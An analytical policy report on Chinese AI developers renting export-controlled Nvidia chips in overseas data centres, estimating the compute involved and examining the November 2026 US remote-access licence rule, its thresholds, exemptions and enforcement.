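The named model from 2026 most likely to have been trained offshore is Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House's account (Stan, *White House*, 2026).

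Kratsios used the word "likely" when describing the purpose of the Thai chips, so that purpose is an inference. Moonshot could have trained K3 on the servers it acquired, whose location he did not give.

The model itself contains some evidence of the chips it was trained on. Before training starts, a program fills a model with random numbers, and their pattern depends partly on the chip that generates them. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, Will DePue recovered traces of these numbers from published models and searched for the hardware that would reproduce them. The method was correct for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their chips. K3 matched the GB200 or GB300, which have 152 processor cores, rather than the B200 or B300, which have 148.

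That is consistent with the GB300s in Thailand. A later report, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026), relays Bloomberg's account of a deal for 32 servers, which Moonshot disputes. At eight chips each, those servers would have 256 chips, about a quarter of the minimum DePue thinks K3 needed. B300s also have the wrong number of cores to have created K3's starting values. So the documents, if genuine, are evidence that Moonshot had Blackwells in China but not that it trained K3 on them.

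DePue's method identifies only the hardware that created a model's starting values, and other hardware may have done the rest of the training. The method also cannot show where a chip was. K3 was probably trained on GB200s or GB300s, but the argument that those chips were in Thailand depends on Kratsios's account.

The results for Alibaba and Tencent are harder to interpret. Their newest models that DePue could test match Nvidia's older Hopper generation, which includes the H800s that China bought legally and the H100s that it could only rent or smuggle. Tencent had reportedly been renting Blackwells in Osaka since the autumn of 2025. Those chips may be serving users, running experiments or training a model that Tencent hasn't published. ByteDance keeps the weights of its main Doubao models private, so outsiders can't test them this way.

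### Evidence that the machines serve users

The Financial Times reports that Alibaba and ByteDance also use the data centres in Southeast Asia to serve overseas clients, as they try to win more of the world's cloud business. Alibaba and Tencent have their own cloud regions in Thailand, and can rent extra chips when those regions run short. Nobody has published how much of this work runs on rented Nvidia chips.

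Moonshot's search for capacity in Europe comes closest to a stated split between training and inference. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, citing CNBC, reports that the company was in talks with at least one data centre about clusters of 8,000 or more chips for inference, and was also interested in capacity for training. If the chips were Blackwells, 8,000 would be about 20,000 H100e, more than the Osaka and Glomfjord clusters combined. But these were negotiations, so they show what one company wanted just before the November rule and don't add to the count of chips in use.

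Foreign demand for Chinese models is growing. The Wire China's *Surrounding American AI from the South* reports that US models' share of downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, fell from 60% to 16% in about four years, partly because of cheap Chinese alternatives. A Jakarta researcher told the magazine that Indonesian developers think Anthropic's Claude is better but always choose the cheapest model. But downloads are a poor measure of rented compute, because an Indonesian company that downloads Qwen can run it on anyone's servers, without Alibaba supplying any computing power.

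TikTok's recommendation system could account for a lot of ByteDance's foreign hardware, and the US rule exempts this kind of work. Some of the work can run on ordinary servers or older chips, so TikTok's size alone doesn't show how many advanced chips it needs.

Users inside China probably account for little of the offshore work. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese-made chips from Huawei and Cambricon have begun to run strong open models in China. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips* describes companies training on Nvidia chips abroad, then bringing the weights home to run on domestic ones. This suits a company with too few good training chips, because inference is easier to spread over many weaker processors.

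### Whether distance rules out large training runs

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies probably can't use their remote compute for large-scale training because of latency, the delay as data travels between two places. This argument is wrong if it refers to the delay between China and the data centre. A reader made the same objection in the article's comments and suggested that Chinese rules on exporting user data were the bigger obstacle.

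Training needs fast connections mainly between the chips. In each step, every chip works on a share of the data or a part of the model, and the chips then combine their results before the next step. A large run repeats this many thousands of times, so slow links would leave expensive chips idle. When all the chips are in one data centre in Johor, these exchanges happen inside it. The connection to Beijing carries commands, progress reports and an occasional saved copy of the model.

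Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Johor, and light travels through optical fibre at roughly 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal takes at least 45 milliseconds to get there and back, and somewhat longer on real cables. An engineer typing a command might notice the delay, but it makes no difference to a two-month training run.

Moving the training data there is a bigger job, but companies need to do most of it only once. Fifteen trillion tokens of text, about what DeepSeek used for V3, take up around 60 terabytes at four bytes per token, which is less than the engineers carried in their suitcases.

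ChinaTalk's claim is more convincing if it means that a company can't easily combine rented chips in Johor, Osaka and Norway for a single training run. In that case, the amount of data is a worse problem than the delay. A model with a trillion parameters produces about 2 terabytes of updates per step at two bytes per parameter. Sending them over a 100-gigabit-per-second line would take 160 seconds, while a whole step inside one cluster often takes less than 30 seconds. Sites can exchange updates less often, though this makes training somewhat less efficient, but a company with one large enough cluster has no reason to split the run across sites.

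### Data rules, lost access and small clusters

Chinese data rules limit what companies can train abroad. Industry insiders told the Financial Times that the tech giants are not allowed to move private data out of the country, so a company that customises a model with a Chinese client's data must train it in China. The law is somewhat less strict, because rules that China's internet regulator issued in 2024 let a company export personal data on more than a million people if it first passes a government security assessment. That requirement is still a serious obstacle for a consumer app with hundreds of millions of users.

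The rules matter much less for the first and largest stage of training, which mostly uses public text and images. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of GDS, told Asia Times that companies can export their data, train a model abroad and import it back. He also sits on DayOne's board, so he has an interest in the business, but his account fits the insiders' if he means data that companies may legally export. A company would likely train its base model in Malaysia and fine-tune it on private data in China. Recommendation systems for Chinese apps would have to stay in China, while TikTok's could run abroad.

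Companies can also lose access to rented chips. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to rent Blackwell chips in Indonesia the same week the United States announced its new rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the price of Tencent's reported contract in Osaka, $150 million would have rented about 1,850 chips for three years, or about 4,600 H100e.

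This risk is arguably worse for serving than for training. A training run takes a few months, and a company can save copies of the model along the way and resume from the latest one elsewhere. A service for foreign customers has to run every day, and the customers may leave if it stops. But the risk is still serious for a lab that relies on rented chips for all its experiments.

The small size of many clusters is less of an obstacle than it seems. DePue estimates the number of chips in a training run as roughly

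6 × active parameters × training tokens ÷ (operations per second per chip × 35% × length of the run in seconds),

where active parameters are the ones the model uses for each token and 35% is the assumed share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves. For DeepSeek-V3 the formula gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, and DeepSeek disclosed 2,048. The table converts DePue's best estimates for newer models at 2.5 H100s per Blackwell.

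| Model | Blackwells | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 500 to 600 | 1,250 to 1,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,000 to 1,500 | 2,500 to 3,750 |
| Ling-3.1-flash (Ant Group) | 1,100 to 1,650 | 2,750 to 4,125 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2,000 to 2,500 | 5,000 to 6,250 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,000 to 3,000 | 5,000 to 7,500 |

INF Tech's cluster in Indonesia and ByteDance's in Glomfjord each have about 2,300 Blackwells, so either could have handled most of these runs in two to three months. The estimates have wide ranges, though, and K3 may have needed as many as 8,000 chips to finish in that time, more than the 5,000 in Osaka. A Chinese company would probably need a campus like Nusajaya for a run several times larger than K3's. Clusters of a few dozen servers are more useful for experiments and for inference, where a handful of chips can answer a request on their own.

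### How much goes to each use

There is no good evidence for what share of the rented compute goes to training models and what share to serving users. Even if all five final training runs in the table had taken place abroad at the same time, they would have needed only 17,000 to 23,000 H100e, about 2% of ChinaTalk's central estimate for rentals. But labs also use a lot of compute for experiments, failed runs and further training after the main run.

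Two rough comparisons, neither based on data about what the tenants run, give very different answers. Corvino estimates that all of China's AI training uses 128,000 H100e. Even if all of it ran on rented chips abroad, it would take up only about one-eighth of the million H100e in ChinaTalk's estimate. OpenAI used roughly half its compute for research and training in 2025. If Chinese tenants divided their rented chips the same way, about 500,000 H100e would go to research and training.

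Better disclosure by AI developers would help only a little. In May 2026, Hugging Face checked the documentation of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its site and found little information on training hardware (*AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*). Even a developer that names its chips may not say where they were, and closed models such as Doubao would still be missing.

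Operators can measure the split much better than outsiders can. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, with heavy traffic between servers and little to the outside. Serving users means handling a continuous stream of small requests, usually with a daily peak and a quiet period at night. An operator could often tell the two apart from power use and network traffic, without reading the tenant's data. The useful figure would be chip-hours per month for each kind of work, because a tenant can switch the same machines from training to serving at any time. Oracle's figures for ByteDance in Johor would be the most valuable.

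## How secure the access is: US law up to November 2026

A Chinese company that rents chips in Johor can use them only while the operator is allowed to supply it, and since November 2026 that has usually depended on a US licence. Operators that already served large Chinese customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one. Because Chinese companies could lose this access, a rented chip counts for less than an owned one in any comparison of future computing power, though this doesn't change how much they were using on a particular date.

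As a rough illustration, suppose a company rents 100,000 H100e on a lease with four years left. It is sure of the first three months and keeps the chips after that only if the operator gets a licence, which has probability *p*. The computing power it can expect, in chip-years, is

100,000 × (0.25 + 3.75*p*).

If *p* is 30%, that comes to 137,500 chip-years, about a third of the 400,000 the same chips would supply if the company owned them. If *p* is 80%, it comes to 325,000. Licensing began only weeks ago, so nobody has a good estimate of *p*.

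### US policy before November 2026

The Commerce Department's first proposal, in January 2024, would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify who their foreign customers were and report any that trained large AI models with potential uses in cyberattacks. It would not have stopped a Chinese company from renting computing power. In December 2024, The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), a consultancy's memo, still described the requirement as a proposal that Commerce might update before the year ended. The requirement had not taken effect by the spring of 2026.

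The Biden administration took a much broader approach in its last week. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, revised the controls on advanced chips and added a control on the weights of some closed AI models. Most countries, including Malaysia and Indonesia, would each have had a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Epoch AI's estimate for the Nusajaya campus in Johor is more than 11 times that quota. The quotas had exceptions for large American cloud companies with a special authorisation, so the campus might still have been possible, but a neocloud like Aolani would have had much less room to grow.

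BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. At the same time, it warned exporters that they might need a licence if they knew a foreign cloud company would train models for Chinese customers for use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Ordinary commercial rentals could continue.

Congress is considering its own law, the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on January 12, 2026. According to *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet or through cloud services. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* reports that the Senate version has sponsors from both parties. In mid-November 2026, however, ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block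 China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, still described the bill only as having passed the House. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate acts first.

The bill still matters because export rules mostly don't cover data centres inside the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says the bill aims to bring some foreign access to US-hosted compute under export control law. *AI Export Controls*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, warns that this bill and a related one would probably also limit AI development in the United States.

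In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security also began to attach remote-access conditions to chip sales. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out when it might approve sales of chips such as the H200 to China. The policy requires the Chinese recipient to screen its remote users, so that a blacklisted company cannot log in to chips that someone else bought legally. It also caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States.

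A government that permits H200 sales to China while restricting rentals of similar chips gives up some of its leverage. This may not matter much yet, because none of the H200s had reached China by April.

### What the November rule requires

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 has one licence requirement based on a data centre's customers and another based on its location. US law applies to a Taiwanese-made chip in Malaysia because US export controls also cover foreign products made with certain American technology.

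The customer requirement applies when a data centre anywhere in the world provides more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. China is one of more than 20 such countries. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, wrongly describes the data centres, rather than their customers, as being in the embargoed countries.

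Splitting a rental between buildings does not necessarily keep it under the threshold. Morrison Foerster says the threshold also covers "linked data centers", sites networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. Putting a covered chip inside a foreign-made server doesn't exempt it either, because the rule applies however small the share of American content.

It is less clear whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all customers together. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers in one passage to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies". A data centre serving ten unrelated Chinese start-ups with 500 H100s each would need no licence under the first reading, but would be far over the limit under the second. Morrison Foerster treats the threshold and how to aggregate customers' computing power as major topics for the public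 comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

The customer requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, so ByteDance could keep renting machines for TikTok's recommendations even if the operator could not get a licence to let ByteDance train Doubao on them.

The location requirement applies to advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the tenant is. It does not apply to companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent, as long as the exporter reports the shipments. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says the reports are monthly. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

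Under the exclusion, Oracle can send chips to Johor without a location-based licence, but it still needs a licence if the chips will supply ByteDance above the threshold. The exclusion is easy to misread as permission for American operators to serve Chinese tenants.

| New chips for a data centre in | Operator's ultimate parent | Chinese customers above the threshold? | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
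| Malaysia | American | No | No, but the exporter must report |
| Malaysia | American | Yes | Yes, because of the customer |
| Malaysia | Malaysian | No | Yes, because of the location |
| Malaysia | Malaysian | Yes | Yes, for both reasons |
| Norway or Japan | Local | No | No |
| Norway or Japan | Local | Yes | Yes, because of the customer |

If the chips have already arrived and the data centre takes on a large Chinese tenant after the rule's publication, that change of use needs a licence. If it already had such a tenant, it must obtain a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". Because the licence must be granted by then, a slow decision could hurt an operator that applied in good time. Some press summaries wrongly describe the 90 days as the time allowed to apply.

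BIS will review applications case by case and could approve some. It says the rule is meant to undermine these companies' ability to train advanced models, so an application to run a customer-service chatbot presumably has a better chance than one for a training cluster.

### The threshold in chips

Twelve million TPP is a very small amount of computing power by the standards of the known deals. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is

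12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. A B200 has a TPP of about 40,000 and a B300 about 60,000, so the limit is 300 B200s or 200 B300s. These round numbers suggest that officials may have had Blackwell chips in mind when they chose the limit. Four of the 72-chip B200 racks that Aolani ordered fit under it, but five exceed it. Even 758 H100s need only about 1.1 megawatts of power for their computing equipment.

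The table compares the limit with the deals that have a chip count, treating INF Tech's Blackwells as B200s.

| Tenant and place | Chips | TPP (millions) | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwells | 92 | 8 |
| ByteDance, Glomfjord | 2,304 B200s | 92 | 8 |
| Tencent (unconfirmed), Osaka | 5,000 B200s | 200 | 17 |
| Tencent, Indonesia (planned) | 6,000 GB300s | 360 | 30 |
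| Tencent (unconfirmed), Sydney (not known to be running) | 10,000 B300s | 600 | 50 |
| ByteDance through Aolani, Malaysia (mostly planned) | 36,000 B200s | 1,440 | 120 |
| The whole Nusajaya campus, Johor | 584,000 H100e | About 9,250 | 770 |

Each of these rentals needs a licence unless it falls under the recommender exception or, in Datasection's case, the newspaper reports about Tencent are wrong. The rule covers indirect access, so Tencent's use of an intermediary doesn't exempt it. At Nusajaya, ByteDance would exceed the limit by renting less than 0.2% of the campus. Alibaba would exceed it with under 1% of the 86,000 chips Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites, if those were H100s. The unnamed company whose engineers flew hard drives to Malaysia would also have been over the limit, at about three times that level if its 2,400 chips were H100s.

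Small rentals remain free of the customer requirement and can still be useful. DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours to train on H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s. The same run would take about 153 days on 758 H100s. A lab willing to wait that long could therefore still train a model of V3's size below the limit, though V3 dates from 2024 and a run as large as Kimi K3's would take far longer. Serving users is easier to divide, since a company can rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators.

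But today's rentals could not all fit under the limit. ChinaTalk's central estimate is about a million H100e, which would have to be spread across more than 1,300 separate, unconnected data centres, each filled to the threshold. If that estimate is roughly right, most of this compute must now depend on licences or the recommender exception.

### The first effects

The supply of new machines stopped before any operator's 90 days ran out. *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (The Straits Times, November 26, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro then told buyers there that their orders would not arrive. The newspaper's three sources did not know whether the halt would end once the companies worked out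 how to comply. Yicai Global quoted an industry insider who called the halt temporary.

The halt may go further than the rule requires. The rule requires licences but doesn't ban shipments outright, and American-owned data centres don't need a licence merely because of where they are. Nvidia probably wants to be sure who its customers' customers are before it ships anything, particularly after the Megaspeed investigation. It is unclear whether American operators in the region are still getting their servers.

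Banks have also halted about $500 million in loans to Aolani, according to the Financial Times as summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026). At the price per chip in Aolani's deal with ByteDance, the loans would have bought about 7,200 B200s, a fifth of the planned cluster. One cloud executive told the newspaper that there was no guidance on how to apply for a licence. The summary also cites a CNBC report that more Nvidia chips have been listed for resale since the announcement, which is consistent with some owners expecting to lose tenants.

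Yicai Global's sources expect the effects to spread to construction. An AI chip industry insider said the region could not use all the output of its data centres without Chinese customers. Chen Jingwei, a data-centre specialist, thinks operators will look for other customers or install alternative chips, including Chinese ones once those are good enough. Washington would find it much harder to cut off the rentals if Johor's data centres used Huawei chips. But China has too few to spare at the moment, and the US government has warned that using them could bring penalties.

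Host governments have so far shown little sign of resisting. Malaysia has told data centres to comply with the American chip rules and decided to advise them against serving Megaspeed and the other blacklisted companies. Singapore's government confirmed just before the rule that it had investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers exported to Malaysia, ABC News reports. These responses don't show that either government likes the new licences. BIS says countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status under US export controls, which gives a country like Malaysia that exports a lot to the United States a strong incentive to comply.

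This also affects what a count of compute by location means in practice. Malaysia physically controls the machines in Johor, but it is using its influence in the same direction as Washington, so a Chinese tenant can't count on Malaysia to protect the lease.

### Whether BIS has the authority

The rule's critics can point out that for more than 15 years BIS's position was that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not an export. Latham & Watkins write that many people saw a gap in BIS's powers and that this helped the Remote Access Security Act pass the House. A cloud company might argue that if Congress needs to pass a law to give BIS power over remote access, BIS doesn't have that power yet.

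BIS can answer that it is still regulating the chips. It has long required a licence to export otherwise unrestricted goods when the exporter knows they are meant for a forbidden use, and serving a large Chinese customer is now one of those uses. Renting out the chips still does not count as an export, so *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule narrows the old position without entirely overturning it.

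That answer is convincing for chips that have yet to leave the exporter. It is also fairly convincing for chips already abroad that get a new Chinese tenant, because US rules define an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's end use or end user. It is least convincing for a tenant that was already there on November 19, because nothing about the chips has changed. This may be why the rule puts such operators' future exports at risk but does not define the continued service as a violation.

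BIS also issued the rule without first asking for public comments, relying, according to Johnson, on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law exempts export controls from most of the ordinary rulemaking requirements and from the usual form of court review, so a company trying to overturn the rule would need less common grounds. A legal challenge is possible, but the prospect of one is a poor basis for signing a five-year lease.

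### Deals signed before the rule

Morrison Foerster's complaint about "contestable" assertions concerns deals that were already running. If BIS concludes that some of these broke the old rules, operators could face penalties for business that most lawyers thought was allowed. The law firm Wiley says US export controls did not previously bar data centres from offering this kind of remote access. Nvidia said at the time that ByteDance's deal with Aolani complied with the rules.

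The government's position has some support for certain deals. Restrictions on helping Chinese military intelligence or weapons programmes applied well before 2026, and so did the ban on selling controlled chips to Chinese subsidiaries without a licence. A "rental" in which the Chinese tenant had really bought the servers through a front company would already have been illegal. But that argument doesn't extend to an ordinary lease between, for example, a Norwegian data centre and a commercial customer. The 90-day period also makes most sense if BIS regards at least some existing services as eligible to continue.

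The uncertainty undermines compliance as well as fairness. An operator that applies for a licence has to tell BIS about a deal that BIS may consider a past violation, so some will prefer to end the contract without telling BIS.

### Whether officials can enforce it

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the government has not published its evidence for choosing the five countries, or shown that new licences would reduce smuggling more than better enforcement of the old rules. This is a fair criticism of the published rule. Others have supplied evidence for Malaysia, including the $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of server trade. There is much less public evidence about Brazil, where ByteDance's large project is still under construction.

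The requirement to know the customer is harder to meet. Tenants can hide behind shell companies, and most cloud companies say they do not monitor what customers run. An operator can check who owns a customer when it signs the contract, but to rely on the recommender exception it needs to keep track of what the customer runs, because a tenant could switch overnight from ranking videos to training a language model. Nscale's lender already required Nscale to monitor the ByteDance subsidiary's use of the Glomfjord chips, so such terms are possible, though they would be more intrusive on a cluster the size of Nusajaya.

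Enforcement should be easiest for the largest rentals. Only a few companies buy tens of thousands of Blackwells, and nearly all of them need Nvidia's cooperation to buy more. Losing access to future exports would end Aolani's planned expansion, for example. A small operator that doesn't want more chips is much less vulnerable to that threat, though the Entity List and the risk to its loans could still deter it. Unlicensed rentals of a few thousand H100e may therefore continue in places where the largest ones do not.

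The rule's future also depends on politics in Washington. The House Select Committee on the CCP supports it, and its chairman, John Moolenaar, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that it closes a loophole China had exploited for years. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, not the Commerce Department. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen that happen with a BIS rule.

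President Trump has said he understands both sides of the dispute between Treasury and Commerce over Megaspeed, and suggested that the Commerce Secretary may have held back to protect relations with China. The administration shelved its Affiliates Rule after Beijing threatened to retaliate, and it could trade away these licence requirements in the same way. Chinese tenants may therefore get their access back, but it would still depend on negotiations between the two governments.

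### What the licences could reveal

BIS wrote the rule without publishing an estimate of the computing power it affects (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad*, 2026). The licensing process could produce one, because a useful application has to identify the data centre, the operator, the customer and its ultimate parent, and the number and type of chips. National totals lack these details. The applications for existing services should all arrive at about the same time.

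The monthly reports cover a different part of the market and should show how many new chips American companies send to Malaysia and the other four countries, including any that Oracle adds in Johor. They record the chips' owner and location but not who rents them, so officials would need Oracle's licence application to identify the tenant. The reports start in November 2026 and cannot show how many of the chips already at Nusajaya serve ByteDance.

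A total from these records would probably be too low because it would leave out rentals below 12 million TPP, recommender systems and data centres in the United States. It would also miss tenants that left before their operator applied, as Moonshot did when it dropped its $150 million deal in Indonesia, and operators that chose to risk not applying. It would best measure the large rentals that both sides want to continue.

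Officials could also overcount chips. A server maker and a data centre might each apply for a licence covering the same machines, and exporters often apply to ship more than they end up shipping. The safest method would be to match applications by site and customer before adding them up, and to separate chips already running from those on order.

Officials would also need to publish the chip models along with any total in TPP. By the usual 8-bit method, licences for 12 billion TPP would cover about 758,000 H100e if all the chips were H100s, but only about 500,000 if they were all B300s.

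The public may see little of this at first. US law keeps individual export licence applications confidential, although the government can release them if it judges that doing so is in the national interest, and congressional committees can request them. Publishing the total computing power supplied to Chinese-parent companies in each host country would reveal no company's secrets, except perhaps in countries with only one or two large tenants.

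Companies that have to inform investors may provide the first public details. Before it sells shares, Nscale will need to say whether it can keep its ByteDance business. Datasection will have to explain what happens to its largest source of revenue. If it applies for a licence to keep serving its unnamed cloud customer, that would be good evidence that the customer's parent is Chinese. The comments due in January could also contain useful numbers, since operators that want a higher threshold have a reason to describe how much of their business it affects.
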